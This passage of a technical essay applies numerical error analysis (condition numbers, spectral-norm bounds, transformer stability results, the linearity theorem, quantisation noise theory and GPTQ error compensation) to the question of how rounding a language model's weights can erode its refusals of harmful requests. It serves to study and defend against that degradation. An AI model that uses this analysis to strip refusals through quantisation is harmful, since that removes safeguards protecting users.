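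TOPIQ's rules work only for smooth calculations, so they don't cover taking a maximum or counting how many values exceed a threshold. For counts, TOPIQ suggests looking at how many values lie close enough to the threshold for an error to carry them across, which again requires knowing their distances from it.

### Forward error, backward error and condition number

Numerical analysts face a similar problem with rounding inside a calculation, and they measure the error in two ways. The forward error is how far the computed result is from the exact one. The backward error is the smallest change in the input that would make the computed result exactly right.

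Suppose a program gives the square root of 2 as 1.414. The forward error is about 0.0002. Since 1.414 is the exact square root of 1.999396, the backward error is about 0.0006. The forward error is 0.015% of the true result, and the backward error is 0.030% of the input.

The condition number is the factor by which a calculation enlarges a small relative error in its input. For the square root it is ½, as the example shows, and for ½v² it is 2, so an error of 1% in the velocity gives an error of about 2% in the energy. It differs from the amplification factor used above in that it applies to small relative errors around one particular input. For small errors,

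relative forward error ≤ condition number × relative backward error, approximately.

Condition numbers can be very large. Subtracting 100.0 from 100.1 gives 0.1, but if each input is off by 0.01%, the result can be off by about 0.02, or 20%. The condition number here is about 2,000, and more careful arithmetic can't reduce it because it is a property of the problem itself.

A scientist can often choose a tolerance from the backward error alone. If a thermometer is accurate to 0.1%, rounding errors equivalent to a 0.01% change in its readings do little further harm. To estimate how far off the result might be, the scientist also needs the condition number.

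Rounding a model's weights fits this description well because, apart from small errors in computer arithmetic, a model with rounded weights computes the exact output for slightly different weights. Comparing the original and rounded weights therefore gives the backward error. The condition number for a given prompt is much harder to find. Weights also have no measurement error from which to judge how much rounding is acceptable.

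### How scientists set tolerances in practice

Some fields set numerical limits directly. According to Cappello and colleagues, combustion researchers want errors kept to about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ around a flame and accept larger ones elsewhere. Climate scientists increasingly compare local patterns in the original and compressed data using a similarity score called dSSIM, after converting both to 256 levels, as if for a colour map. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and the usual threshold is 0.99919, or 0.995 for more aggressive compression.

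Precision tuning finds the tolerance for each variable in a program by experiment. Rubio-González and colleagues (2013) built *Precimonious*, a tool that takes a program, sample inputs and a limit on the error in the final result. It lowers the precision of many variables at once and runs the program. If the result is too inaccurate, it splits the variables into smaller groups and tries again, until it finds a combination that is accurate enough and faster. It sped up some programs by up to 41%.

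*Precimonious* needs only a way to run the program and check the answer, not a formula for how errors spread. Its results hold only for the inputs tried, because another input might have a much larger condition number. A developer could tune a language model in the same way, layer by layer, but would have to run safety tests on quantised versions instead of predicting the outcome.

Climate scientists can also base tolerances on natural variability, because the weather in their simulations is chaotic. Baker and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Evaluating the Impact of Data Compression on Climate Simulation Data*, ran the same climate model 101 times with tiny differences in the starting temperatures. The runs drifted apart, and their spread showed how much the simulated climate varies naturally. The researchers then compressed one run and checked whether it still looked like a member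 of the group.

The test measured how far each value lay from the average of the other runs, in units of the spread at that location, and combined these distances into one score. A compressed run passed if its score fell within the range of the uncompressed runs. Choosing settings separately for each variable allowed the data to be compressed by a factor of up to five while staying within natural variability. The test can be run without knowing what calculations will later be done on the data, but it requires many runs and can miss damage that its scores don't measure, so a small change in rare extremes might pass unnoticed.

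Klöwer and colleagues (2021), in *Compressing atmospheric data into its real information content*, choose the tolerance from the data alone. They test whether each binary digit at one grid point helps to predict the same digit at the next. The leading digits usually do, since neighbouring temperatures are similar. The last digits are close to random, so they treat them as carrying no real information. Most of the atmospheric variables they studied had fewer than 7 bits of real information per value. By rounding away the other bits, they kept 99% of the real information and made the data 17 times smaller than its 64-bit form.

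The method assumes that meaningful digits follow a pattern across neighbouring values. This is reasonable for atmospheric data, but adjacent weights in a language model are rarely similar. The same test would find almost no real information in a weight matrix, even though the model cannot work without its weights.

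## Carrying an error bound through the layers of a network

When a developer rounds a model's weights, every layer gives a slightly different result, which the next layer takes as its input. A bound on the final error must therefore account for how much each layer can enlarge the error it receives and how much error its own rounded weights add. He, Chen and colleagues, in *Understanding and Estimating Error Propagation in Neural Networks for Scientific Data Analysis*, derived such a bound for networks that stand in for slow simulation code. Scientists may compress the data they feed to these networks and quantise the networks to run them faster, so the bound covers errors in both the input and the weights.

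### The spectral norm as an amplification factor

A basic layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix W and applies a fixed function to each entry of the result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the input is off by a vector Δx, the product is off by W·Δx. He and colleagues mostly measure such errors by their length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

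The spectral norm of a matrix, written σ, is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. It is therefore the worst-case amplification factor for an error passing through the multiplication. For example, if a matrix doubles a vector's first entry and halves its second, an error of 0.1 becomes 0.2 in the first entry but 0.05 in the second. The spectral norm is 2, the larger of the two factors. A program can estimate σ from the weights alone, without running the network.

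The fixed function cannot enlarge the error if its slope never exceeds 1, which is true of ReLU. Two layers with spectral norms of 1.5 and 2 can therefore enlarge an input error at most threefold, and k layers can enlarge it at most by a factor of σ₁ ⋯ σₖ. Some networks also have a shortcut that adds the input of a group of layers to the group's output. The bound for the group is then the product plus the shortcut's own spectral norm. If the shortcut passes the input on unchanged, its norm is 1, and the bound for the two layers rises from 3 to 4.

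No entry of a vector can be larger than the vector's length, so a limit on the length of the error vector also limits the error in each output. That limit can be loose, though. If 100 outputs are each off by 0.01, the error vector has a length of 0.1, ten times its largest entry.

### The error from rounded weights

Rounding replaces W with slightly different weights, and the difference multiplies the layer's input h. Suppose that the rounding errors are spread evenly within the quantisation step q and are unrelated to each other and to the input. Each error then has a variance of q²/12. Each output adds up one such error for every input, multiplied by that input, so its standard deviation is q·‖h‖/√12, where ‖h‖ is the length of h. Over all the outputs of the layer, the length of the error is about

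q · √(number of outputs) · ‖h‖ / (2√3).

If every input lies between −1 and 1, ‖h‖ is at most the square root of the number of inputs. For a layer with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a step of 0.01, the rounding term is

0.01 · √(100 · 100) / (2√3) ≈ 0.29.

This is the length of the error over all 100 outputs, so a typical output is off by about 0.029. The figure assumes that the errors in the weights partly cancel. If every weight were off by the full half-step of 0.005 in the same direction and every input were 1, the length would be 5.

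To cover a whole network, He and colleagues add up the rounding terms of all the layers. Layer l has nₗ outputs and a step of qₗ, the network has n₀ inputs, and σₛ is the norm of the shortcut, or zero if there is none:

‖Δy‖ ≤ (σₛ + σ₁ ⋯ σₖ) · ‖Δx‖ + Σₗ (σ̃₁ ⋯ σ̃ₗ₋₁) · [qₗ√(n₀nₗ) / (2√3)] · (σₗ₊₁ ⋯ σₖ),

where σ̃ᵢ = σᵢ + qᵢ√min(nᵢ₋₁, nᵢ) / √3.

The factors in front of the square bracket bound the size of the input to layer l. They use σ̃ instead of σ because that input has already passed through rounded matrices, whose norms may be slightly larger than those of the originals. The factors after the bracket bound how much the later layers can enlarge the error that layer l adds.

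For example, a network with no shortcut might have two layers, each with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a step of 0.01. The layers have spectral norms of 1.5 and 2, and the input has an error of length 0.1.

| Source of error | Calculation | Contribution to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1.5 × 2 × 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Rounding in the first layer | 0.289 × 2 | 0.58 |
| Rounding in the second layer | (1.5 + 0.058) × 0.289 | 0.45 |
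| Total | | 1.33 |

The output itself can have a length of up to 30, so this error is at most about 4% of the largest possible output.

Because input error and rounding error contribute separately, a scientist can divide a total tolerance between them. The program that He and colleagues propose sets aside a share for quantisation, chooses the number format that fits within it, and uses the remainder to compress the data more. At a tolerance of about 10⁻³, this made their networks run about five times as fast.

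The formula uses a single step size for each weight matrix, and He and colleagues leave smaller groups for future work. Since 4-bit language models often use a separate scale for every 16 or 32 weights, a developer would have to extend the rounding term before applying the formula to them.

### Tests on combustion and satellite networks

He and colleagues tested the bound on three networks. The first is small, with two hidden layers, and predicts the reaction rates of nine chemical species in burning hydrogen. The second has eight hidden layers and uses 13 measurements of a simulated diesel-like flame to predict three rates that describe how its components mix. The third is ResNet18, an 18-layer network with shortcut connections, which sorts satellite images into ten types of land use.

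They compressed the input data with SZ, ZFP and MGARD, using five batches. Separately, they rounded the weights to three shorter floating-point formats and to 8-bit integers, and ran the rounded networks on three models of graphics processor. The observed error stayed below the bound in every case, and the bound was about an order of magnitude larger.

The bound also reflected differences between formats and networks. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 uses fewer of them for significant digits, and both its predicted and observed errors were considerably larger. With 8-bit integers, the relative error exceeded 1% in two of the three tasks. The flame network was more sensitive than the hydrogen network, with a relative input error of 10⁻³ changing its output by about 10⁻², compared with 10⁻³ for hydrogen.

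A tenfold overestimate is good by the standards of this kind of theory, but a user who trusts the bound may still keep about three more bits per number than necessary, because each extra bit halves the quantisation step. Three extra bits may be acceptable to someone choosing between 16-bit and 32-bit formats, but they would lead a developer to use seven bits when four are enough.

The tests also stopped at 8 bits. For the satellite network, they measured errors in the numerical values the network uses to pick a land type, not how often its choice changed.

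The bounds were this tight partly because He and colleagues trained the networks to have small spectral norms. During training, they divided each weight matrix by its spectral norm and multiplied it by a learned number, which became its new norm. They also added a penalty on the squares of these numbers. Forcing every norm to be 1 would have kept errors even smaller, but the network could then never amplify small differences in its input, and some physical processes do.

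The penalty matters more as networks get deeper. The flame network has nine weight matrices. If each had a spectral norm of 1.2, the bound would multiply an input error by about 5. If each had a norm of 3, the bound would multiply it by nearly 20,000. A developer who quantises a released language model inherits the norms from its original training. Further training might reduce them, but it would also change the model, so its refusals would need testing again.

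### Normalisation, feedforward blocks and attention

He and colleagues leave transformers, the type of network behind most language models, for later work because attention needs its own equations. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues derived these equations for a standard transformer design in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025).

Each transformer layer has an attention block and a feedforward block, which processes tokens separately. Both read from the residual stream, a running vector for each token. Each block normalises a copy of this vector, computes an output from it and adds that output back to the stream. The stream acts as a shortcut around the blocks and carries any existing error forward along with the data.

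Normalisation divides the residual stream vector by a measure of its size. An error of length 0.1 in a vector of length 1 is still about 0.1 afterwards, but in a vector of length 10 it shrinks to about 0.01. The amplification factor therefore depends on the vector's length, which the spectral norm of a weight matrix does not measure.

Normalisation layers come in two common versions. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the entries before dividing, while RMSNorm, which newer models tend to use, skips the subtraction. Budzinskiy and colleagues found that either can be more sensitive than the other to errors in its input. However, RMSNorm itself adds little rounding error whatever the input, whereas LayerNorm can add more if one entry is far larger than the rest. In the worst case they describe, this extra error grows with the square root of the number of entries, which is a factor of 64 for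 a vector of 4,096 entries.

The feedforward block in recent models multiplies two computed vectors entry by entry. Suppose two corresponding entries are 3 and 4, and each is too high by 0.1. Their product is then 12.71 instead of 12, an error of 0.71. With entries of 30 and 40, the same errors would put the product off by 7.01, so the amplification factor again depends on the activations. Budzinskiy and colleagues show that most of the rounding error in this block comes from the matrix multiplications and from quantising their inputs, and little from the nonlinear function.

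Attention uses softmax to turn the scores between a query and the keys into weights that add up to 1. Softmax depends on the absolute differences between scores, so the same relative error changes the weights more when the scores are large. If there are two tokens and both score 100, each gets a weight of 0.5. Changing the scores by 1%, to 101 and 99, changes the weights to 0.88 and 0.12. If both scores are 10, a 1% change gives weights of only 0.55 and 0.45.

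The effect of an error on the attention weights also depends on how close the scores are. If one of two scores leads the other by 10, its token has a weight of 0.99995, and an error of 1 in each score cannot bring that below 0.999. The weights are most sensitive to error when the two scores are nearly equal. Budzinskiy and colleagues prove that, for small errors, the sum of the absolute changes in the weights is at most the largest absolute error in the scores.

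The amplification factor of a complete attention block has a proven limit that grows with the square of the length of the longest token vector. Normalisation bounds that length, so the factor is finite. The limit doesn't depend on the number of tokens, which matters for models that read very long texts. Rounding errors inside the block could still add up over many tokens, but trained models usually give nearly all the attention weight to a few of them. In an example with a million tokens of which about 100 matter, the limit on the error is about 140 times the largest relative error of a single rounding, instead of about a million times.

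The analysis leaves out the attention cache and mixtures of experts. It also assumes that every rounding error is a small fraction of the number being rounded. This assumption holds reasonably well for floating-point formats, but not for 4-bit integers with a shared scale, where a small weight can be rounded to zero, an error of 100%.

### Growth with depth

A block passes on the error it receives and adds the change that this error causes in its own result. The bound for the block therefore multiplies the incoming error by 1 plus some positive number. If this factor is 1.5 in every block, 32 blocks multiply an error by

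1.5³² ≈ 430,000.

An error of one millionth at the start could become 0.43 at the end. If each block also adds a rounding error of 0.01, the bound on the total error exceeds 8,600. The bound is still true, but it allows the final scores to change so much that any token could rank first. At two blocks per layer, 32 blocks make up only 16 layers, and many models have more.

Errors compound more slowly when the residual stream grows, because normalisation shrinks them more when the vector is longer. Budzinskiy and colleagues include this effect by assuming the stream's length grows as a power of the block number m. The table shows their formula applied to a factor that starts at 1.5.

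| Length of the residual stream | Factor at block m | Total over 32 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.5 | about 430,000 |
| Grows as √m | 1 + 0.5/√m | about 94 |
| Grows as m | 1 + 0.5/m | about 6.5 |

The bound in the last row would be good enough to use, but in real models the number in place of 0.5 is much larger. Budzinskiy and colleagues calculated this number from the weights of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model, and found it to be far above 1. If it were 10, even the bound in the last row would be about 1.5 billion. They call their worst-case bound "practically vacuous" for this model.

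They also measured how errors actually grow by running GPT-2 XL with 32-bit numbers and comparing the results with a 64-bit version on 100 passages of 1,024 tokens. In a copy with random weights, the error grew more slowly with depth than the theory predicted. In the trained model, it grew exponentially but slowly.

The bound is so far off because it assumes that every block receives an error pointing in the direction which that block enlarges most. For example, a matrix that doubles one entry of a vector and halves the other 99 has a spectral norm of 2, but it shrinks an error spread evenly over all 100 entries to about half its length. The worst case would happen in a deep network only if each block turned the error towards the next block's most sensitive direction.

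The theory was better at predicting what leaves the relative error unchanged. It implies that multiplying the matrices that write to the residual stream by a constant should make the stream and its error grow together, so the relative error stays the same. This held for the model with random weights. It also held for the trained model, except where multiplying by somewhere between 2 and 5 changed how the stream itself grew. A theory can therefore identify what affects the error without giving a useful limit on its size.

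Even this partial success used 32-bit arithmetic. The largest rounding error with 4-bit integers, about 7% of the largest value in a group, is roughly a million times the relative error of a 32-bit number. The formulas also drop terms that depend on the square of the error, which are negligible at 32 bits but may not be at 4.

From about 2017, researchers had some success proving things about small networks with programs called verifiers. Some verifiers carry a lower and an upper limit for every number through a network to prove that no input in a given range can change the answer. Simple versions do not record how numbers are related. If x lies between 0 and 1, for example, they place x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. More careful versions record these relationships, but the computation required limited them to networks far smaller than a language model.

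### Controlling or ranking local errors

One response to exponential bounds is to stop trying to limit the final error and look at one calculation at a time. Budzinskiy, Gloser and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, do this for the scores that attention feeds into softmax. Their method first computes all the scores with few digits. It then checks which ones softmax is most sensitive to and recomputes only those with 32-bit numbers. If a score is y and the resulting weight is z, the rule is to recompute it when

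2 · z · (1 − z) · |y| > τ,

where τ is a threshold that the user chooses. With a threshold of 0.1, a score of 10 that gets a weight of 0.5 needs recomputing, since the left side is 5. A score of 10 with a weight of 0.999 does not, since the left side is about 0.02.

On GPT-2 XL, recomputing 0.9% of the scores made arithmetic with 7 fractional bits as accurate as arithmetic with 10. Recomputing the same number of randomly chosen scores made no difference. Budzinskiy and colleagues compared the model's next-token probabilities with those of a full 32-bit version. The gap fell by a factor of 12 when they recomputed 0.3% of the scores and by a factor of 385 when they recomputed 7.6%, and the top prediction changed less often.

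LAMP makes calculations more accurate but leaves the stored weights alone, and Budzinskiy and colleagues say that it doesn't address quantisation. If a 4-bit weight is wrong, computing with it at 32 bits only gives a more precise version of the wrong result. The method also doesn't bound the error in the final scores. The work suggests, however, that a few calculations account for much of the damage, and that a formula can find them without testing the model's behaviour.

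Baek (2026), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, instead estimates how much each layer contributes to the final error. The estimate for layer l is

Gₗ = Mₗ · (1 + ρₗ₊₁) ⋯ (1 + ρₖ) / (length of the final vector).

Here Mₗ is the estimated size of the error that arises in layer l, and each ρ describes how strongly a later layer responds to small changes around its actual input. Using the actual input gives a tighter estimate than a bound that must hold for every possible input. The total can still be far too high because the formula multiplies many factors, but an overestimate that affects all layers alike doesn't change their ranking.

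Baek tested the estimate in 18 runs of the smallest GPT-2 with 16-bit numbers, using a 32-bit version as the reference. The sum over all layers correlated with the measured error in every run, with an average correlation of 0.37. This weak relationship accounts for about 14% of the variation between passages. Leaving out the later layers' response reduced the average correlation to 0.21.

To check the ranking of layers, Baek replaced one layer at a time with its 32-bit version and recorded how much the final error fell. The estimate put 64% of layer pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. About half of the layers it ranked in the top three belonged there.

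The ranking was still useful for limiting rare large errors. In a separate experiment during training, Baek adjusted the normalisation in layers chosen by the estimate. The largest relative error averaged 0.31%, compared with 0.85% when the same number of adjustments were made in randomly chosen layers. The average final error hardly differed. A developer might use such a score to decide which layers to test first or keep at higher precision, but a correlation of 0.37 is too weak for setting a refusal tolerance. The experiments covered only 16-bit formats, whose errors are much smaller than those of a 4-bit model.

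### The linearity theorem

The average damage from rounding turns out to be much easier to predict than the worst case. Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, measure the relative error tₗ of each weight matrix as the length of its rounding error divided by the length of the original weights, treating both as long vectors. If these errors are small enough, the expected perplexity of the quantised model is approximately

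original perplexity + α₁t₁² + α₂t₂² + … + αₖtₖ².

The constants α describe how much perplexity depends on each layer, and they don't depend on the rounding method. Errors from different layers add up instead of multiplying. Each layer's constant includes the effect that later layers actually have on its error for ordinary text.

Suppose a model has a perplexity of 7.32 and two layers with constants of 20 and 5, and rounding gives each layer a relative error of 0.1. The predicted perplexity is 7.32 + 20 × 0.1² + 5 × 0.1² = 7.57. One extra bit halves a layer's error, which divides that layer's contribution by four. Adding the bit to the first layer lowers the prediction to 7.42, but adding it to the second lowers it only to about 7.53. A developer who knows the constants can choose the best number of bits for every layer under a limit on the total size. Malinovskii and colleagues say that a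 program can solve this problem for a full language model in seconds. DeepSZ, an earlier compressor for network weights, similarly adds up the estimated accuracy losses from individual layers.

The theorem has three conditions besides small errors:

- **The original weights are at a local minimum of perplexity.** No small change to them makes perplexity lower. At such a point the slope is zero, so the damage grows with the square of the error. This condition is unnecessary if the method's rounding errors average out to zero.
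- **Perplexity changes smoothly near those weights.** It has no jumps or sharp corners there.
- **Within a layer, only the size of the error matters.** Errors of the same length do about the same damage whatever their direction, and errors in different layers don't make each other better or worse.

The third condition is the most surprising, because a weight that multiplies large activations should matter more than one that multiplies small ones. Malinovskii and colleagues report that it holds approximately in the language models they checked. Their quantisation method also mixes groups of weights before rounding, which spreads the error more evenly.

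In tests, the theorem predicted perplexity well from 3 to 8 bits, a range that includes four-bit quantisation. The tests also covered versions of Llama 3.1 8B below 3 bits, which fell outside the range where the theorem applies. No worst-case bound for transformers has done as well at four bits, and the theorem needs no assumption about the spectral norms.

It is less clear what the theorem implies for GPTQ, which can increase the errors in the weights to keep a layer's output accurate. Malinovskii and colleagues say their result is not directly relevant to the problem GPTQ solves. This gap matters because GPTQ caused the largest loss of refusals in Kadadekar's comparison.

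Even an accurate prediction of perplexity can miss a loss of refusals. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the first word of a refusal, and rounding cuts its probability from 0.9 to 0.1. The model will now usually comply with requests it used to refuse, but its perplexity rises only from 7.32 to about 7.3202. A layer that refusals depend on could therefore have a very small α, and a program that distributes bits to minimise perplexity might give that layer too few.

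The conditions don't carry over to refusal either. A refusal rate measured on a fixed list of prompts isn't smooth, because it jumps each time a prompt switches between refused and answered. A developer could instead use the average probability that the model gives to refusing, which is smooth. But the original weights need not be at a maximum of that probability, because training also rewards helpfulness. If the slope isn't zero, the main effect of a small rounding error is proportional to the error instead of its square, and it can strengthen or weaken refusals depending on the error's direction. Two quantised models with equal relative errors in every layer, and therefore the same predicted perplexity, could then refuse at different rates.

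## Uniform, input-independent error and where it fails

Worst-case bounds become useless in deep networks because they allow for every rounding error adding to all the others. Sharper estimates assume that the errors behave like random noise and partly cancel. For the layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, this assumption cut the estimated error from 5 to 0.29. It combines four claims:

- **Even spread:** an error is equally likely to fall anywhere between minus half a step and plus half a step.
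- **Independence from each other:** one rounding error reveals nothing about the next.
- **Independence from the input:** the errors are unrelated to the numbers being rounded and to the numbers they later multiply.
- **Equal size:** the step is the same everywhere, so errors are typically as large in one place as in another.

### Classical quantisation-noise theory

The claim that rounding error is spread evenly across each step goes back to the engineer W. R. Bennett. *Quantization* (Gray and Neuhoff, 1998) credits his 1948 paper with the first analysis of rounding with very small steps. If the step is narrow enough, values are about equally likely to fall anywhere inside it. The error then averages zero and has a variance of q²/12, where q is the step. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this result to model weights on the stated condition that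 there are many allowed values, but a 4-bit format has at most sixteen.

*Statistical Theory of Quantization* (Widrow, Kollár and Liu, 1996) shows that the noise model is accurate for normally distributed values even when the step is as large as one standard deviation. The errors are then almost uniform and almost uncorrelated with the values, even though each value determines its own error. With a step of 0.10, a weight of 0.234 always becomes 0.20, but across many different weights, large values are about as likely as small ones to be rounded up. For most other distributions, the step has to be much smaller than the standard deviation.

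Related values can also have nearly uncorrelated errors. Widrow and colleagues calculate that when two normally distributed values have a correlation of 99%, their rounding errors have a correlation of about 1%, even with a step as large as one standard deviation. *On the whiteness of high-resolution quantization errors* (2001) proves that as the step shrinks, errors in related values become uncorrelated but not necessarily independent.

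Jimenez, Wang and Wang show in *PCM Quantization Errors and the White Noise Hypothesis* that errors can never be independent in a redundant system, which stores more numbers than it needs to describe a signal. They also found that the noise model was far from valid when the rounding was coarse. Language models have some of this redundancy. Mistral-7B's feedforward block, for example, expands a vector of 4,096 entries to 14,336, so the longer vector's entries cannot all vary freely.

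The equal-size claim comes from the device that the theory describes, a quantiser with one fixed step for every value.

If rounding errors are independent and average zero, their sum grows much more slowly than in the worst case. *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Bhola and Duraisamy, 2024) gives formulas for both cases. In 16-bit half precision, each operation has a relative error of up to 1/2048. After 4,096 operations, the worst-case formula no longer gives a bound, because the individual limits add up to 200%. The formula for independent errors that average zero gives a limit of about 9% at 95% confidence. But if the errors tend to have the same sign, the total can again grow in proportion to the number of operations.

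Ordinary 4-bit weights meet the condition for normally distributed values. In a group of 32 such weights, the largest is typically about 2.3 standard deviations from zero. Dividing by 7, the largest 4-bit code, gives a step of about a third of a standard deviation. With 2-bit symmetric codes (−1, 0 and 1), the step would be 2.3 standard deviations, well outside the condition. Four bits are therefore enough for the noise model to describe normally distributed weights, and its failures at that precision have other causes.

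### Error distributions in scientific compressors

Lindstrom (2017), in *Error Distributions of Lossy Floating-Point Compressors*, measured the errors of ten compressors on data from five simulations. In a turbulence simulation, SZ's errors were spread almost evenly over the full range the error bound allowed, and their distribution depended only weakly on the data. SZ predicts each value and rounds the difference between the value and its prediction using a fixed step size, and classical theory covers this kind of rounding.

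ZFP's errors were closer to a normal distribution, with many small errors and few near the limit. This is because its inverse transform mixes the coefficient errors, three times in three dimensions, and sums of many independent errors tend towards a normal distribution whatever the distribution of the individual errors.

Neither compressor's errors correlated much with the data. The errors of FPZIP, an older compressor, had a correlation close to −1 because it drops trailing digits, which moves every value towards zero. Rounding to the nearest value instead removed most of this effect in a similar compressor.

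Errors at different points were less independent. On the turbulence data, Lindstrom measured how strongly errors were correlated across the grid when SZ and ZFP each used about a third of a bit per value, and the measure was 16 times higher for SZ. Fox and Lindstrom (2024) later found, in *Enhancing ZFP*, that ZFP's errors are biased. Its way of cutting off bits leaves coefficient errors between −2/3 and 1/3 of the cut-off, or between −1/3 and 2/3, and neither range is centred on zero. The inverse transform spreads this bias over the block in a regular pattern. They propose small changes to the program that remove the bias.

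SZ-type compression also produced uniformly distributed errors on data from a neural network. In *A Novel Memory-Efficient Deep Learning Training Framework via Error-Bounded Lossy Compression*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2020) used cuSZ, a version of SZ for graphics processors, to compress the activations of image networks during training. They plotted the errors in one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, every 50 training steps. With an error bound of 10⁻⁴, the distribution was uniform each time.

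The researchers added uniform errors to the activations and measured the effect on the gradients, the numbers that training uses to update the weights. The gradient errors followed a normal distribution, as the theory predicts for sums of independent errors. Compression cut the memory for AlexNet's activations from 407 MB to 30 MB without reducing the network's accuracy.

Runs of exact zeros were an exception, because the compressor could turn all of them into the same small non-zero value. Jin and colleagues therefore reset such values to zero and corrected their formula to account for the share of zeros.

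These results support the noise model under conditions that favour it. The error bound of 10⁻⁴ fixed the quantisation step at 0.0002 throughout the data. A 4-bit language model has far coarser steps, and their size varies between groups of weights.

### Outlier channels and unequal error

If every weight in a group lies between −0.1 and 0.1, 4-bit symmetric rounding has a step of 0.1/7, or 0.014. If one weight is 2.0 instead, the step becomes 0.29, and all the other weights round to zero because their magnitudes are below 0.14.

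The assumptions of equal size, even spread and independence from the input all fail. A weight of 0.08 now has an error of −0.08, and a weight of −0.05 has an error of 0.05. Each error is the negative of the original weight and so moves it to zero, much as FPZIP's errors all move values towards zero.

Such extremes are more common in activations than in weights. An outlier channel is a coordinate of a model's internal vectors with values far larger than the rest. *RUQuant* (2026) found that most coordinates vary little while a few fluctuate widely. Researchers distinguish normal outliers, which recur in the same channels for most tokens, from massive outliers, which are much larger but appear in only a few tokens. *DuQuant++* (2026) measured MXFP4 rounding errors in Llama-3-8B. The errors varied widely between layers and were especially large at the input to the feedforward block's final matrix,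 where massive outliers are concentrated.

An average can hide large errors in individual channels. Some methods rescale each channel before rounding, and *QAM-W* (2026) measured how this affects the errors in one layer of Mistral-7B. As the rescaling became stronger, the squared error in the median channel changed by a factor of less than 1.3, but the largest squared error in any channel grew about 50-fold. If refusals depended on the channel with the largest error, a developer who checked only the median would miss the increase.

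Floating-point formats such as FP4 produce unequal errors by design. *KBBQ* (Whalen, Ito and Sakamoto, 2026) replaces the equal-size claim with a rule that the typical error is proportional to the value. The resulting formula, tested on six models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, predicted that moving from an 8-bit to a 4-bit floating-point format would raise the error relative to the result by 12.0 decibels, a factor of 16. The median measured increase was 13.2 decibels, a factor of 21. Part of the difference probably arises because the two formats share each scale across different numbers of values.

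Integer formats can also be described well on average if the theory allows for different steps. Federici, van Breugel and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Quantization Error*, derive the ratio of signal to rounding error in a layer's output, with both measured as averages of squares. When only the weights are quantised to b bits, the ratio is approximately

12 · (2ᵇ − 1)² · C · A.

The concentration C compares the squared size of the weights with the squared range their scales must cover, so outliers lower it. The alignment A measures how well the main directions of the activations match those of the weights. Each extra bit raises the ratio about fourfold.

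Federici and colleagues tested a version of this formula that also covers activation rounding against measured errors in Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B, at 4 and 8 bits. This version was accurate for nearly every layer, over ratios from about 3 to 100,000. The exception in the Llama model was a layer where the start-of-text token produced a massive outlier and dominated the calculation.

This is good evidence that the noise model describes average error. But both tests averaged their measurements of each layer or matrix multiplication over many inputs, while a refusal depends on what happens with one particular prompt.

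### Fixed weight errors and changing inputs

Weight errors are the same for every prompt, so averaging over repeated runs does not remove them. If the weight error in a layer is ΔW and the incoming vector is h, the layer's output changes by ΔW · h.

For example, take two weights of 0.34 and 0.33 with a quantisation step of 0.1. Both round to 0.3, with errors of −0.04 and −0.03. The output is off by −0.07 for the input (1, 1), but by only −0.01 for (1, −1), because the errors nearly cancel. Prompts that produce vectors like (1, 1) therefore always have larger output errors than prompts that produce vectors like (1, −1).

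The difference between inputs can be much larger in a real layer. For one output that adds up 4,096 products, an input vector in a random direction typically produces 1/64 of the error produced by a vector of the same length that lines up with the weight errors. The total error, measured as the length of the error vector over all outputs, varies much less. If the weight errors are independent and the matrix is square, even the worst input direction gives only about twice the typical length. A developer who checks only the total error could therefore miss a large shift in the one output that matters.

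Prompts with similar meanings may also produce similar activations. Suppose rounding typically shifts a refusal score by 0.1 on each of 100 harmful prompts. If the shifts are independent, the average score typically moves by only 0.01. If all the prompts produce nearly the same vector in the affected layer, their scores shift together and the average moves by about 0.1. Correlated errors in simulation data have the same effect on an average over neighbouring points.

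Rounding each weight up or down at random can make its error average zero. A weight of 0.234, for example, would become 0.2 with a probability of 66% and 0.3 with a probability of 34%. But a developer makes this random choice only once before publishing a model, so everyone who uses it gets the same fixed errors. The zero average is over all the versions that might have been published, which doesn't help the people who use this one.

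Activation and cache errors depend on the input, so they change with the prompt. When a prompt produces a large outlier in a token's vector, the quantiser uses a coarse step for that token, and it uses the same step every time the prompt is run.

### Error compensation in GPTQ

GPTQ makes rounding errors depend on one another by design. After each rounding step, it adjusts the weights not yet rounded to compensate for the error so far on its sample text, called calibration data.

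Zhang and Saab (2023), in *SPFQ*, analyse a closely related method. It goes through the weights of one output in order and keeps a running total u of the error on the sample data. If Xₜ contains the sample inputs for weight wₜ, the next value to round is

wₜ + (Xₜ · u) / ‖Xₜ‖².

The second term is the weight change that would best cancel the accumulated error. The full method also accounts for errors in the inputs from earlier layers.

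The weights are again 0.34 and 0.33, and the only sample input is (1, 1). Rounding the first weight to 0.3 leaves the output short by 0.04. The method adds 0.04 to the second weight, giving 0.37, and then rounds it to 0.4.

| Method | Rounded weights | Error for (1, 1) | Error for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 0.3 and 0.3 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| With compensation | 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.03 | −0.11 |

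Compensation more than halves the error on the sample input and makes the error on the other input eleven times as large. The second weight is now off by 0.07, more than half a step. Real calibration data contain many different inputs, so the difference is usually smaller. Compensation still favours inputs that resemble the calibration data, and harmful requests may not resemble them. This could help explain why GPTQ caused the largest loss of refusals in Kadadekar's comparison, although that comparison did not isolate the cause.

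Theory can still give guarantees for such methods. Zhang and Saab prove error bounds for a whole network, but only for its output on the sample data. They use random rounding because fixed rounding creates dependencies that become intractable after a few layers. To apply such a bound to refusals, a developer would have to include harmful requests in the sample, and the bound still wouldn't cover a request worded differently.

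### Feedback from generated tokens

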